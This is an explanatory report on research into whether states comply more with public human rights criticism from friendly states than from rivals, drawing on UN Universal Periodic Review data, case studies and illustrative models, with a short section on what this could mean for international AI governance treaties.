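# How the Identity of the Criticizing State Affects Compliance and Defiance

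## What it means for one state to shame another

Governments regularly criticize other governments in public for breaking rules that both sides profess to accept. Scholars of international relations call this shaming, or "naming and shaming", and most of their research on it concerns human rights. For a long time they mainly asked whether shaming improves the target state's conduct. More recently, some have asked whether the effect depends on who is criticizing, and in particular on whether the critic is a friend or an enemy.

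Azerbaijan provided an unusually clear example in spring 2013, when it went through the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), the UN process in which states review each other's human rights records and each target accepts or declines every recommendation. Slovakia, with which Azerbaijan had no quarrel, asked it to ensure the full enjoyment of freedom of expression. Armenia, which had fought Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh and whose forces still held land there, also asked it to ensure freedom of expression, including for opinions that differ from the government's. According to the UN Human Rights Council's report of the session, Azerbaijan rejected the Armenian request because it came from a state that was occupying Azerbaijani territory and because it fell outside the scope of the review. The second reason is hard to believe, since Azerbaijan went on to accept Slovakia's request about the same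 right. *Recommendations & Pledges* (2014), compiled by UPR Info, a non-governmental organization that follows the process, lists 162 recommendations to Azerbaijan, which accepted 158 of them "totally or partially" and rejected the other four, all from Armenia.

The contrast is striking, but it may not be due only to who was asking. Armenia's other three recommendations dealt with the conflict itself, and Azerbaijan seems to have rejected all four together. Its delegation also never specified which of the 158 it accepted only in part. At the next review, in 2018, the pattern was less clear. UPR Info's *Responses to Recommendations* (2019) lists six Armenian recommendations that Azerbaijan refused even to consider, but also 74 from other states that it declined. Azerbaijan accepted Russia's suggestion that it continue its work to develop freedom of speech, and declined Sweden's request that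 it unblock the websites of independent and opposition media. Russia had asked for almost nothing and Sweden for something specific and unwelcome, so the difference in the replies may have had little to do with which state was asking. Azerbaijan even accepted an appeal for free expression from Argentina while declining a rather similar one from Peru. Isolating the effect of the critic's identity requires holding the demand constant and examining a great many cases.

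### The terms

Shaming is public criticism of a state by another actor for breaking a norm, a shared standard of proper behaviour. It is meant to change the state's conduct or damage its standing. On this definition, a private protest through an embassy is not shaming, because it has no audience, and neither is a bare threat. *Backlash*, the political scientist Rochelle Terman's doctoral dissertation (2016), likewise treats the appeal to collective norms as essential. Sanctions and aid cuts often accompany shaming, so it is hard to tell which of them influenced the target.

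The phrase "or damage its standing" is included because critics have mixed motives. In an interview with the University of Chicago, Terman named three reasons why states shame: to enforce a norm, to win approval from an audience, and to stigmatize the target. A government that mostly wants to stigmatize an enemy may not mind if the enemy doesn't change its behavior. When researchers report that shaming "failed", they mean it failed to improve the target's conduct, which is not always the critic's aim.

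In this report, the critic is the state or body that does the shaming, and the target is the state it criticizes. An ally is a state that has a formal defence pact with the target, while states that are merely friendly or like-minded are "aligned". Writers often use "ally" more loosely. Terman, for instance, counted Brazil among Iran's allies in a University of Chicago podcast, though the two have no such pact. The distinction is useful because *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten 2017), a statistical study of some 41,000 UPR recommendations, measures military alliance separately from geopolitical affinity. Affinity means how closely two states' foreign policies agree, and the study estimates it from votes in the UN General Assembly.

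A rival is a state that the target competes with for security or status and expects to be in conflict with again. In 2013, Armenia was Azerbaijan's rival but Sweden was not, even if its advice was unwelcome. Many states vote differently at the UN without being rivals, so findings about low affinity are only indirect evidence about rivalry.

Four more terms describe what the target does next. Acceptance is a promise to change. Compliance is an actual change in the criticized conduct, in the direction that the critic asked for. Defiance is open refusal of the criticism, with or without a change in conduct. Backlash is an outcome worse, from the critic's point of view, than if nobody had said anything. (Terman's dissertation uses "defiance" for an increase in norm-breaking that shaming provokes, which is backlash in the vocabulary used here.)

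A state can defy its critics and still end up doing what they asked. In 2009, Uganda's parliament took up a bill imposing harsh penalties for homosexuality. Western donors condemned it, and some suspended aid. President Yoweri Museveni eventually signed it in front of the international media, openly defying them. Uganda's constitutional court then struck the law down because parliament had passed it without a quorum. In an interview for *State shaming often ineffective*, published by CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, Terman interpreted the ruling as Museveni's way of killing the law without appearing to give in to foreigners. If so, Museveni publicly defied the donors but gave them, for a time, the result they had asked for.

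### Three claims that need different evidence

In an essay for Public Seminar, Terman argues within a few paragraphs that criticism between friends is more effective, that criticism of rivals often backfires, and that leaders earn rewards at home for standing up to foreign pressure. The ideas fit together well, and it is easy to slide from one to the next. But they amount to separate claims about the world:

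- Targets concede more to aligned critics than to rivals.
- A rival's criticism leaves things worse than silence would have.
- The reason is that yielding to a rival looks weak.

To test whether targets concede more to aligned critics, a researcher has to compare critics. The researcher collects many demands, matches them by topic and severity, and checks whether the replies vary with the relationship between the two states. The matching is essential because Terman and Voeten found that aligned states make milder recommendations on average, and mild recommendations are easy to accept. A raw count of acceptances would therefore make aligned critics look more effective than they are. Their study controls for both severity and topic, and it is strong evidence on this claim.

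To tell whether a rival should have kept quiet, we need to compare its criticism with silence, not with a friend's criticism. Suppose a government makes 40 of every 100 changes that its friends ask for and 10 of every 100 that its rivals ask for. If it would have made five of those 10 changes anyway, and none of the other 90, the rivals' criticism did some good. If it would have made 20 of the rivals' 100 changes unprompted, their criticism did harm, even though the compliance rates are the same. Terman and Voeten acknowledge that they have no outcome data for countries that received no recommendations.

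Watching what happens after the criticism is also not enough. Azerbaijan's record on free expression was bad in the year after its 2013 review, but Human Rights Watch (2013) had already described a "dramatic deterioration" since mid-2012, months before the review. Critics tend to speak up when things are getting worse, so a decline that follows criticism may be the continuation of whatever drew the criticism rather than backlash. To identify backlash, the researcher needs to estimate how the decline would have gone without the criticism. The Uganda case also complicates any attempt to link backlash to rivalry in particular, since the governments that provoked the angry reaction were donors on good terms with Uganda.

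The claim about weakness is an explanation, and it is the hardest of the three to test. It depends on what a government loses, at home or abroad, when others see it give in to a particular critic. Terman and Voeten suggest, but do not test, that a government may suffer for "kowtowing" to an enemy. They also offer two other reasons why a target might brush off a rival. It may regard the criticism as a cynical smear, and it has no valuable relationship to protect by going along. Either would produce the same pattern of replies even if nobody cared about looking weak. The political scientist Jack Snyder offers another possible explanation in an article on backlash, which the Saltzman Institute at Columbia University summarizes. He argues that people can easily hear shaming by cultural outsiders as contempt for their group and respond with anger or denial, which can happen even when the states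 are not rivals.

These explanations call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires observing the audience. If yielding to a rival is politically damaging, people should judge a leader more harshly for making a concession to a rival than for making the same concession to a friend. Governments should also be more willing to give a rival what it wants when they can do so quietly or credit the change to somebody else, as Museveni perhaps did with the court. If disbelief is the obstacle, a quiet channel should make little difference, but confirmation of the facts by a neutral body should help a good deal.

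### What studies measure

Researchers who ask whether shaming "works" have looked at four different outcomes: official replies, public opinion, policy, and conduct on the ground.

Official replies are the easiest to collect, since the UPR obliges each government to answer every recommendation in public. But accepting a recommendation takes little effort. In 2013 Azerbaijan accepted many requests to protect journalists and activists. The following year, by Human Rights Watch's count, the authorities arrested or convicted at least 10 journalists, bloggers and social media activists on spurious charges. Replies are still some guide to what governments will do. Terman and Voeten cite a calculation by UPR Info that governments had fully or partly implemented 48% of the recommendations they accepted about two and a half years after a review, against 19% of those they had not. Part of the gap is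 presumably because governments accept what they already intend to do. Terman and Voeten treat acceptance as a meaningful sign of compliance, but say that their results cannot establish how the UPR affects human rights practice at home.

Survey experiments measure public opinion. In one experiment from Terman's 2023 book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Americans read about a human rights organization that campaigned against abuses in criminal justice. When the organization targeted the United States instead of other countries, respondents supported it less, were less willing to donate to it, and became more nationalistic. This is good evidence that people resent outsiders criticizing their country, but it does not show that their resentment would lead a government to change its policy. It also does not show that they would resent criticism from a rival more than criticism from a friend, because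 the critic was the same organization in both versions.

Policy means laws, decrees and formal decisions, and it can move in the opposite direction from opinion. In Terman's account of Uganda, a court struck down the anti-gay law while hostility to gay people became more deeply rooted in national identity. A researcher would record a success for the donors by coding only the court ruling, but a backlash by looking only at public attitudes.

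Conduct on the ground covers what police, courts and officials do to people. It is usually what critics say they care about and the hardest of the four to measure, partly because abusive governments hide it. A study described in openDemocracy, with data on more than 400 activities by human rights organizations, found that their public criticism influences how states behave, but only under the right conditions. The critics in that study were private organizations, so the result may not apply to criticism by a rival government.

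A finding about one outcome therefore can't be applied to another until someone tests the link between them. Voters may rally behind a leader who then makes the change that foreign critics demanded anyway, and Azerbaijan may politely accept criticism in Geneva without changing how the police behave in Baku.

### Why the evidence is about human rights, and why the question arises for AI

Research on shaming draws heavily on human rights cases for two practical reasons. Human rights bodies have almost no power to enforce their findings, so criticism is the main tool available, and scholars have had to ask whether it has any effect. The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) has also produced a record that few other fields can match, because it covers every UN member and states publicly answer each recommendation they receive.

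Efforts to limit the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could end up depending on criticism in much the same way. Governments could agree on a pledge-and-review treaty, in which each state would write its own commitments, such as testing powerful models before release, and report on how it had kept them. The other states would then review the report and criticize any shortcomings. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change works roughly like this. Since there is no penalty for breaking a pledge, the arrangement depends on criticism having some effect. The two states whose pledges would matter most, the United States and China, are rivals and already quarrel over AI, including over distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

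Terman and Voeten suggest that other peer-review institutions may show the same patterns as the UPR, but say this needs further research. There are reasons to be cautious about applying these patterns to AI. Human rights criticism usually concerns how a government treats its own people, so the critic seldom suffers from the abuse. A state that criticizes a rival's AI practices is also a competitor, and may be a victim if something goes wrong. That could make its alarm more sincere, or make the target more suspicious of it. AI norms are also newer than human rights norms. By Terman's estimate, the core human rights treaties have an average ratification rate of about 92%. In the CISAC interview, she concluded that shaming is most likely to work when the target is a strong ally and already shares the norm. The United States and China are not allies, and their agreement on what counts as a violation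 would have to come from the treaty itself.

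## Why a rival's criticism may be harder to accept

Rochelle Terman's theory begins with what states get from one another. *The shamer's dilemma* (Conley Tyler, 2026), a review of Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, quotes the book's list: security cooperation, economic exchange, membership of international organizations, and prestige. A government that offends its partners may lose some of these goods, so when a partner criticizes it in public, it has to consider the relationship as well as the conduct in question. It gets much less from its rivals and therefore has less to lose by ignoring their criticism.

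Most earlier scholars gave less weight to the critic's identity. Some held that governments want to belong to a community of respectable states and conform under peer pressure. Others held that a government with a bad record finds it harder to get trade deals and aid. In both accounts, the pressure came from the international community in general, and a critic's political motives only weakened it. Terman and Erik Voeten, her co-author on the UPR study, argue instead that criticism has force because of politics. A government learns from a friendly state's complaint which of its practices might end the friendship, and it could not learn that from a perfectly impartial report.

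In his review of Terman's book, David Forsythe finds the basic idea familiar but is impressed by her evidence for it. He gives the example of the war in Gaza in late 2023, when Iran loudly denounced Israel's conduct while the United States more quietly urged it to take care with civilians. Forsythe presumes that Israel dismissed Iran's criticism but gave Washington at least some attention. There are several possible reasons for this. Israel may have thought Washington sincere and Tehran not (credibility), or it may have needed American weapons (leverage). It may have found the idea of doing as Iran asked humiliating (the cost of yielding), or its citizens may have resented being lectured by an enemy (threat to group identity). These mechanisms usually all make a rival's criticism harder to accept, but what the rival could do to get a better hearing depends on which one is at work.

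### Credibility

An accusation is weak evidence if the accuser would have made it even if it were false. In her Public Seminar essay, Terman argues that people typically criticize a friend only when they care a great deal about the norm, whereas a rival often has something to gain by criticizing whatever the facts are.

A small calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how much this can matter. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a reported violation is serious at 0.3. The target's ally dislikes making trouble, so it speaks up with probability 0.3 if the violation is serious and 0.03 if it is not. A rival speaks up with probability 0.9 if the violation is serious and 0.6 if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

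- After the ally speaks: (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.03) = 0.09 / 0.111, or about 0.81.
- After the rival speaks: (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69, or about 0.39.

The rival criticizes far more of the serious violations than the ally does, but it also criticizes most of the minor ones, so its criticism is only weak evidence that a violation is serious. The ally is ten times as likely to criticize a serious violation as a minor one, while the rival is only one and a half times as likely. The observer still should not ignore the rival completely, because its criticism raises the probability that the violation is serious from 0.3 to 0.39. The rival's silence would be more informative, and should lower the observer's estimate from 0.3 to about 0.10.

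Governments that want to deflect criticism can exploit this. According to Rosa Aloisi's review of Terman's book, when the United States accused China of persecuting people in Xinjiang, Beijing attacked America's treatment of its own minorities and argued that Washington wanted to stigmatize China rather than promote human rights. In the terms of the example, Beijing was trying to convince observers that the rival's 0.6 should be 0.9. If they accepted that, the American criticism would leave their estimate at 0.3, where it started. Terman similarly argues in *Response to David Keen's Review of The Geopolitics of Pressure* (2025) that hypocrisy weakens critics because people who notice it infer that the critic is using the norm as a weapon.

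The calculation fits citizens and third countries better than it fits the target government, which normally knows what its own police have been doing. Terman and Voeten concede that the UPR rarely brings new abuses to light. But the government can learn from criticism how much the critic minds. A friend that complains in public risks some damage to the relationship, which suggests it may take further steps if nothing changes. A rival's complaint is a weaker sign of this because the rival risks almost nothing by making it.

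### Leverage

Whether a government ignores criticism it believes is true depends partly on the critic's leverage, meaning what the critic could withhold and how likely it is to do so. The critic doesn't have to threaten anything. Terman and Voeten assume that governments anticipate their partners' reactions and adjust beforehand.

A country that supplies weapons or aid can cut them off, and the country that receives them often has less to bargain with. Terman and Voeten therefore expected governments to be more receptive to criticism from their arms suppliers and donors. Their evidence supported this prediction better for arms than for aid.

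Terman's main example of unused leverage is Saudi Arabia. The United States was hesitant to criticize the Saudi government after the journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in 2018. By Terman's account, the criticism it did make still led the Saudi government to release some political dissidents. She argues that the government would have made larger reforms if the Biden administration had kept up the pressure instead of recognizing the crown prince's immunity. That may be right, but it is a guess about something that never happened. Releasing dissidents is also a rather indirect response to criticism of a murder, so it is hard to be sure that the criticism was the reason.

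### The cost of yielding

Terman also argues that once people associate human rights pressure with foreign domination, politicians cannot go along with it without appearing to submit to an enemy. Giving in may also lead the rival to conclude that it can ask for more next time, a concern central to Daniel Drezner's theory of economic sanctions.

Terman's most detailed case is that of Sakineh Mohammadi Ashtiani, whom an Iranian court had sentenced to death by stoning for adultery. In 2010 and 2011, Western governments and activists campaigned loudly on her behalf. On the University of Chicago podcast, Terman doubted that Iran's top leaders cared much about Ashtiani herself, but said that once her case had become an international fight, they could not give in to what they saw as Western bullying. According to Terman's book, Iranian officials came to defend the stoning law as essential to their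 religious authenticity and political autonomy. Then Brazil, which was on good terms with Iran, joined the criticism and offered Ashtiani asylum, and Iran did not stone her.

Terman thinks Brazil's pressure on Iran was much more effective than France's. That may be true, but Iran had heard from both countries by then, and they differed in several ways at once. Brazil was probably more credible as a critic, had a friendship it could withdraw, and was less humiliating to give in to. The case is consistent with the idea that states resist a rival's criticism because yielding would be humiliating, but we can't separate that effect from the effects of the other differences.

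A simple decision rule makes the problem clearer. Let *v* be the value of the relationship to the target, *p* the chance that refusing will destroy that value, *b* what the criticized practice is worth to the target, and *k* the cost of yielding. The target yields if

*p* · *v* > *b* + *k*

The left side is what the target expects to lose by refusing, and the right side is what it gives up by agreeing. The numbers below are again illustrative.

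| Critic | *p* | *v* | *p* · *v* | *b* | *k* | *b* + *k* | Target's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Yield |
| Rival | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Refuse |
| Rival, with no cost of yielding | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refuse |

The target yields to its ally and refuses its rival, as Terman's theory predicts. But it would refuse the rival even if yielding did not make it look weak, because it values the criticized practice more than the little it would lose by refusing. So the refusal alone does not show that fear of looking weak caused it.

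The penalty for yielding, *k*, changes the decision only when *p* · *v* is more than *b* but less than *b* + *k*. This can happen when the rival is also a valuable partner, such as a major customer. If *v* were 10 instead of 2, the target would expect to lose 5 by refusing, so it would give up a practice worth 3 unless yielding also carried a penalty of 3. It can also happen when the rival asks for something trivial. If *b* were 0.5, the target in the table would agree when *k* was zero and refuse when *k* was 3. Researchers looking for the fear of weakness should therefore study rivals with real leverage or requests that are trivial to grant.

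In 2013, Azerbaijan refused Armenia's request to promise free expression, though it made the same promise to Slovakia. Armenia's request was perhaps easy to grant, since the promise should have been no harder to make to one country than to the other. But Azerbaijan had so little to lose in its relations with Armenia that even a tiny *b* could account for the refusal.

Cases in which the same government grants a rival's request in private but refuses it in public would be more revealing. The criticized practice and the relationship with the rival are worth the same to the government in both settings. If anything, the government should be more willing to yield in public, because a rival that has staked its prestige on a request is more likely to retaliate if refused. A public refusal after private agreement would therefore suggest that the government expects being seen to yield to harm it.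 However, the rival's credibility could also explain the difference, since a rival that asks privately gives up the chance to embarrass the government and may seem more sincere. If a government agreed to a private request and backed out only after an accidental leak to a newspaper, new doubts about the rival's motives could hardly explain the reversal. The government would most likely be reacting to the public audience.

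Credibility can affect both *p* and *b* in the rule. A government that thinks its friend is criticizing it only as a formality will assume that a refusal does little harm, so *p* is low. A government that comes to believe the practice is harmful may value it less, so *b* falls. The rule treats *b* as fixed, but the Iranian case calls this into question. If officials came to see the stoning law as a symbol of independence because foreigners attacked it, the criticism made the law more valuable to them.

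### Why criticism is most common where it works least

A close partnership gives a critic leverage, but criticism can also damage a relationship the critic benefits from. Saudi Arabia threatened economic retaliation when other governments criticized it over Khashoggi's death, and President Trump said publicly that he would not put oil prices and Saudi spending at risk. Many Muslim-majority countries have kept quiet about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, which Terman attributes to fear of harming profitable ties with Beijing. She calls such risks "enforcement costs".

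A state usually has much less to lose by criticizing a rival than by criticizing an ally. In 2014, Senator Ted Cruz introduced a resolution to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Some people in China urged their government to respond by changing the American embassy's address to "Snowden Street". Neither gesture was likely to free or protect anybody, but politicians can win approval at home with such gestures whether or not they work. Terman points out that a critic whose main aim is to stigmatize a rival may even prefer the violations to continue, because each one is another occasion for criticism.

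This pattern already follows from the credibility example, where the ally speaks up in about 11 cases out of 100 and the rival in 69, roughly six times as often. The ally is believable because it rarely criticizes minor violations. If allies criticized each other as freely as rivals do, observers would have to discount allies' criticism just as heavily. Urging governments to be franker with their friends would therefore help if friends now stay silent about serious violations, but not if they started complaining about everything.

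Friendly states usually criticize when they care strongly about the issue, and perhaps when they already have some hope of success. Part of their better record at winning compliance may come from this selection. A friendly state that started criticizing at random would probably do worse than those in the data.

### Do people resent rivals, or outsiders in general?

Credibility, leverage and what a state loses by yielding all depend on relations between states. Social psychologists have studied a simpler reaction, people's dislike of hearing outsiders criticize their group. Matthew Hornsey, who has done much of this work, calls it the intergroup sensitivity effect. In an early experiment from 2002, described by Liang et al. (2021), Hornsey and his colleagues found that Australians were more defensive when a foreigner criticized Australia than when another Australian did.

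People may resist outside criticism more because they suspect the critic's motives than because they think the critic doesn't know the country. Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, ran three experiments to test whether this resistance comes from social identity or from people's judgements of the critic. In an article from the University of Queensland (2004), Hornsey said that the reaction did not seem to be an objective response to the critic's qualifications or experience. He attributed it to suspicion about motives, since people assume that an insider means well. *Shooting the messenger* (2013) also found that people rejected critical outsiders regardless of the quality of their arguments.

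The resentment can also affect what people do. In five experiments with 787 participants, *Beyond motivated reasoning* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2018) found that people would pay to punish outsiders for critical comments. Participants also rejected offers from such critics in a bargaining game where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Because they gave up money, their hostility is harder to dismiss as something they merely express in questionnaires.

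However, Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, note that most of the classic studies had too few participants to detect such effects reliably. They also report that uninvolved bystanders consider it inappropriate for members of one group to criticize another, so part of the reaction may come from a general rule of good manners rather than from wounded identity. In some experiments, outsiders were better than insiders at getting people to change their intentions. Rösler et al. (2021) link the intergroup sensitivity effect to negative judgements about the critic, so it overlaps with credibility.

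A bigger difficulty is that these experiments compare fellow citizens with foreigners but don't distinguish friendly countries from rivals. Slovaks and Armenians are both foreigners to an Azerbaijani, so the basic effect doesn't explain why an Azerbaijani would accept criticism from Slovakia but reject it from Armenia. To explain that, we have to assume that people see friendly countries as partly on their side, or that they suspect rivals of worse motives than other foreigners. Both assumptions seem plausible, but testing them requires experiments that vary which foreign country is speaking.

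In *Backlash against human rights shaming*, Snyder (2019) accepts that shame is a powerful motive but thinks it often works against the people who try to use it, especially when cultural outsiders appear to condemn local social practices. This account is based on status and emotion and does not require rivalry, so a target may react badly even to a friendly, generous and entirely sincere country that seems to look down on it.

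Snyder's explanation seems to fit Uganda better than a theory based on rivalry does. Uganda's Western critics were donors with plenty of leverage, so by the decision rule *p* · *v* should have been large. Terman can still explain what happened, because she argues that Ugandans saw the pressure as former colonial powers telling them what to do, so President Museveni could not back down without political damage at home. On that account, yielding was damaging because of history and status, not because the donors were rivals, so *k* cannot be assumed to be low for all partners and high for all enemies.

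Terman's and Snyder's accounts overlap. In her dissertation, Terman argued that defiance is more likely when the target has weak ties to the critic, when the critic is biased or inaccurate, and when the criticism denigrates the actor instead of the behaviour. The last condition is very similar to Snyder's worry about contempt. The campaign for Amina Lawal, whom a Nigerian court sentenced to stoning in 2002, met several of these conditions, though no rival state was involved. Western groups sent protest letters, some of which got the facts of the case wrong and stereotyped Nigerian Muslims. Nigerian women's rights activists publicly asked them to stop, and reported that some officials had become more committed to carrying out the sentence.

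Tone and rivalry are also hard to separate in practice, because rivals tend to be ruder. Conley Tyler quotes Terman's finding that geopolitical allies criticize each other "in less offensive, demanding, and sensationalist ways". Snyder's and Terman's theories disagree most clearly about culturally distant partners and culturally similar rivals. Snyder would expect trouble when the United States condemns Saudi social customs, however close the partnership. Terman would expect the Saudis to take that criticism more seriously than the same words from Iran.

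### What reviewers have questioned

In *Beyond the Backlash*, Kate Cronin-Furman (2025) praises the book's attention to critics' mixed motives and multiple audiences, and thinks these insights apply beyond relations between states. Cronin-Furman means this as a compliment, but it raises a question about the theory's scope. If private organizations can provoke the same backlash, as they did in Nigeria, then geopolitical rivalry is only one possible cause. Terman and Voeten also deliberately limited their statistical study to pairs of states, leaving out citizens and other onlookers, although what a government loses by yielding depends on them.

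David Keen, who has written his own study of shame, agrees with much of Terman's argument and suggests that critics appeal to values they share with the target. Terman agrees in *Response to David Keen's Review of The Geopolitics of Pressure*, but for a different reason. She argues that such appeals work because they signal that the critic is sincere and wants to cooperate. She doubts that the target has to believe in the norm, since people who move to a new culture often change their behaviour under social pressure to fit in, even when its norms are foreign to them.

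If that is right, a rival could in principle improve its chances by choosing its words better. But a hostile government can talk about shared values as easily as a sincere one, and targets know this. The appeal to shared values would be more convincing if the critic accepted some burden or risk itself, for example by admitting to the same failing or submitting to the same inspection it demands of the target.

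Keen also points out that shaming often comes with sanctions. A government under sanctions can blame the critic for its people's suffering. Shortages make people more dependent on government patronage, and those who can get around the sanctions profit. Sanctions meant to make a government comply may therefore strengthen it.

Terman recommends engaging with abusive governments over the long term rather than isolating them. Keen has some sympathy with this, but his most serious objection is that engagement can easily become silent complicity. He believes it did in Sri Lanka in 2008 and 2009, when the government was attacking both the Tamil Tiger rebels and Tamil civilians. Western governments missed major opportunities to press it over "safe zones" that were plainly unsafe. He also argues that reluctance to shame Sudan's government did great harm during a famine in the late 1980s, and that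 public exposure, when it finally came, helped end the famine. Terman's reply does not address this objection.

She would expect criticism to work in Sudan, which was then a tentative partner of the West, so the case is not quite a counterexample to her theory. But Keen adds that Sudan later turned towards the Middle East, and that Western governments lost leverage they have never recovered. The decision rule treats the value of a relationship as fixed, but using the relationship to apply pressure may destroy that value. A government deciding whether to criticize a partner therefore has to consider whether this is the occasion to use its influence. Keen thinks Western governments should have used theirs sooner in Sudan, where people were starving.

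## What the UN's human rights peer review shows

The Universal Periodic Review (UPR) is a good place to test whether targets concede more to aligned critics, because dozens of governments address the same target on the same day and it must answer each of them in public.

### How a review works

The UN set up the review in 2006 together with the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states. The Council replaced a commission that many states had joined mainly to protect themselves from criticism or to criticize others. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, hoped that reviewing every country in turn would make the new system less selective. The first cycle of reviews ran from 2008 to 2011, the second from 2012 to 2016 and the third from 2017 to 2022. The fourth is due to end in 2027.

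Each review follows the same steps:

1. The target writes a report on its own record. The UN human rights office adds material from UN bodies and from private organizations.
2. The target presents its report in Geneva at a meeting of about three and a half hours. Any other UN member may speak and make recommendations, but together they have only 140 minutes.
3. Three states, picked by lot, compile a report that lists every recommendation and the state that made it.
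4. The target announces which recommendations it accepts. It "notes" the others, which is the diplomatic term for declining them.
5. The target has about four and a half years to act before its next review.

Accepting a recommendation creates no enforceable duty. The legal scholar Michael Lane (2026), in *The Universal Periodic Review and the UK*, still considers it meaningful, because the government approves the recommendation and agrees to let others examine its progress at the next review. Governments may publish a progress report halfway through the cycle, but only 89 have done so.

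### What Terman and Voeten measured

Terman and Voeten studied all 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions, which covered the first reviews of 192 countries and the second reviews of 112. For each recommendation, they knew who made it, who received it, what it was about and whether the recipient accepted it.

UPR Info had sorted the recommendations into five categories, largely by their first verb. Terman and Voeten reduced these to three levels of severity to measure how much each recommendation demanded.

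| Severity | Typical request | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest | Share best practices, request technical assistance | 96% |
| Middle | Encourage or engage with something | 84% |
| Most demanding | Change a specific law or practice | 56% |

Hardly anyone would call the mildest recommendations shaming, since many of them are compliments.

The UN voting scale that Terman and Voeten used to measure affinity is useful but imperfect. In 2021, it put North Korea and Syria almost as far apart as North Korea and the United Kingdom, although North Korea regularly praises Syria in the UPR.

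Terman and Voeten then estimated how the chance of acceptance varied with affinity among recommendations of the same severity on the same broad issue. They sorted issues into eight categories, such as migration, or speech and political participation. They also controlled for whether the two states were in the same region and how much their records differed on abuses such as torture.

Some governments accept nearly every recommendation, and some critics habitually ask for things that few governments will grant. Terman and Voeten accounted for these differences by giving every target and every critic its own baseline (fixed effects). If Azerbaijan accepts most recommendations from everybody, its replies to Slovakia support the theory only to the extent that they are more favourable than usual. They could not give each *pair* of states its own baseline, because most pairs met only once or twice.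 Features of a particular pair, such as a common language or a colonial past, could therefore still affect the results.

### Aligned states ask for less

Before looking at the replies, Terman and Voeten examined who criticized whom. States made recommendations in only a quarter of the 58,224 possible pairings of a critic with a target. Because the states that spoke may have differed from those that stayed silent, they used a statistical model that first estimates whether a state will speak and then how severe its recommendation will be.

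States aligned with the target were more likely to speak, but their comments were milder. A rise of one standard deviation in affinity (a typical difference between pairs of states) lowered average severity by 0.13 on the three-point scale. Formal allies were milder by only 0.04, and states that bought weapons from the target by 0.09. Donors were also gentler with countries that received a large share of their aid.

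Tunisia was still a dictatorship when it was reviewed in 2008, but more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke congratulated it on its human rights performance. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy. France, another donor and the former colonial power, avoided the subjects of torture and free expression.

The time limit gives governments a reason to arrange this kind of support, since every friendly speaker leaves less time for the others. China seems to have done so in its most recent review. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's UPR* describes both support and criticism, and says Beijing persuaded many states to praise its record.

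But aligned states sometimes make demanding recommendations. Terman and Voeten counted 1,454 recommendations at the most demanding level from formal allies of the target and 339 from states that sold it arms, enough to study what happens when a partner asks for something difficult.

### Targets accept more from aligned states

Target states were six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation when the critic's affinity with them was one standard deviation higher. For the most demanding recommendations, the difference was eight points. The results for other kinds of relationship were less consistent.

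| Relationship | How the critic behaved | How the target replied |
|---|---|---|
| Critic and target vote alike at the UN | Milder | Accepted more |
| Critic and target have a defence pact | Slightly milder | Accepted more, but only when the model left out affinity |
| Critic sells arms to the target | No clear difference | Accepted more |
| Critic gives aid to the target | Milder | Mixed results |

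A six-point difference is noticeable but not huge. If the effect is roughly constant, acceptance rates for two critics two standard deviations apart would differ by something like 12 points, or 16 on the most demanding recommendations. The subject can matter just as much. Among the most demanding recommendations, those about women, children and trafficking were 16 points more likely to be accepted than the study's reference category, and those about migration were 12 to 14 points less likely. A friendly government's request for a change in migration policy may well do worse than an unfriendly government's request for a law against trafficking.

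Terman and Voeten's finding is firmer for like-minded states than for treaty allies. When they included affinity in the model, they could no longer detect a separate effect of alliance, although alliances may still matter. France and Germany are allies that vote alike, so their replies to each other cannot show which of the two ties matters. Separating the ties requires pairs like the United States and the Philippines, which have a defence pact but often vote differently, or Germany and Switzerland, which have no pact but often vote alike.

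Like-minded states may also accept each other's recommendations because they already agree about human rights. If Norway asks Denmark to strengthen a protection that most Danes support, Denmark can accept regardless of its friendship with Norway. UN votes partly reflect such shared beliefs, and controlling for the general subject of a recommendation does not remove their influence. Governments were also more willing to accept recommendations from their arms suppliers. Since a government can buy weapons from a state whose values it does not share, this result fits leverage better than agreement. Aid should give donors similar leverage, but the evidence for an effect of aid was weak.

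Targets were also more likely to accept recommendations from critics with better human rights records than their own. This fits the credibility explanation, since a state that respects a norm can more plausibly claim to care about it. Terman and Voeten judged that strategic ties had at least as much influence.

These results are only indirect evidence about rivalry, since many critics with low affinity for the target are not its rivals. A target that declines a recommendation also usually just leaves its conduct unchanged, which is not backlash.

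### Do rivals ask for harder things?

*Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (Terman and Joshua Byun, 2022) found that states tend to criticize rivals over issues that threaten the rival government's hold on power, and to raise safer issues with friends. A government can improve maternity care without weakening itself, but it may lose office if it releases opposition leaders or permits free elections.

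This offers another reason why targets refuse rivals. The rival is asking for the end of a practice that is worth more to the target (a larger *b* in the decision rule discussed earlier). The target might refuse such a request from any state.

Terman and Voeten's controls for issue and severity remove some of this difference, but probably not all of it. Their category for speech and political participation could include both a request to train journalists and a request to free the government's main opponent. Suppose that, within one such category, a target accepts 80% of safe requests and 40% of threatening ones, no matter who makes them. If 70% of its friends' requests are safe but only 50% of its rivals' are, it will accept 68% of its friends' requests and 60% of its rivals', an eight-point gap even though it ignores who is asking.

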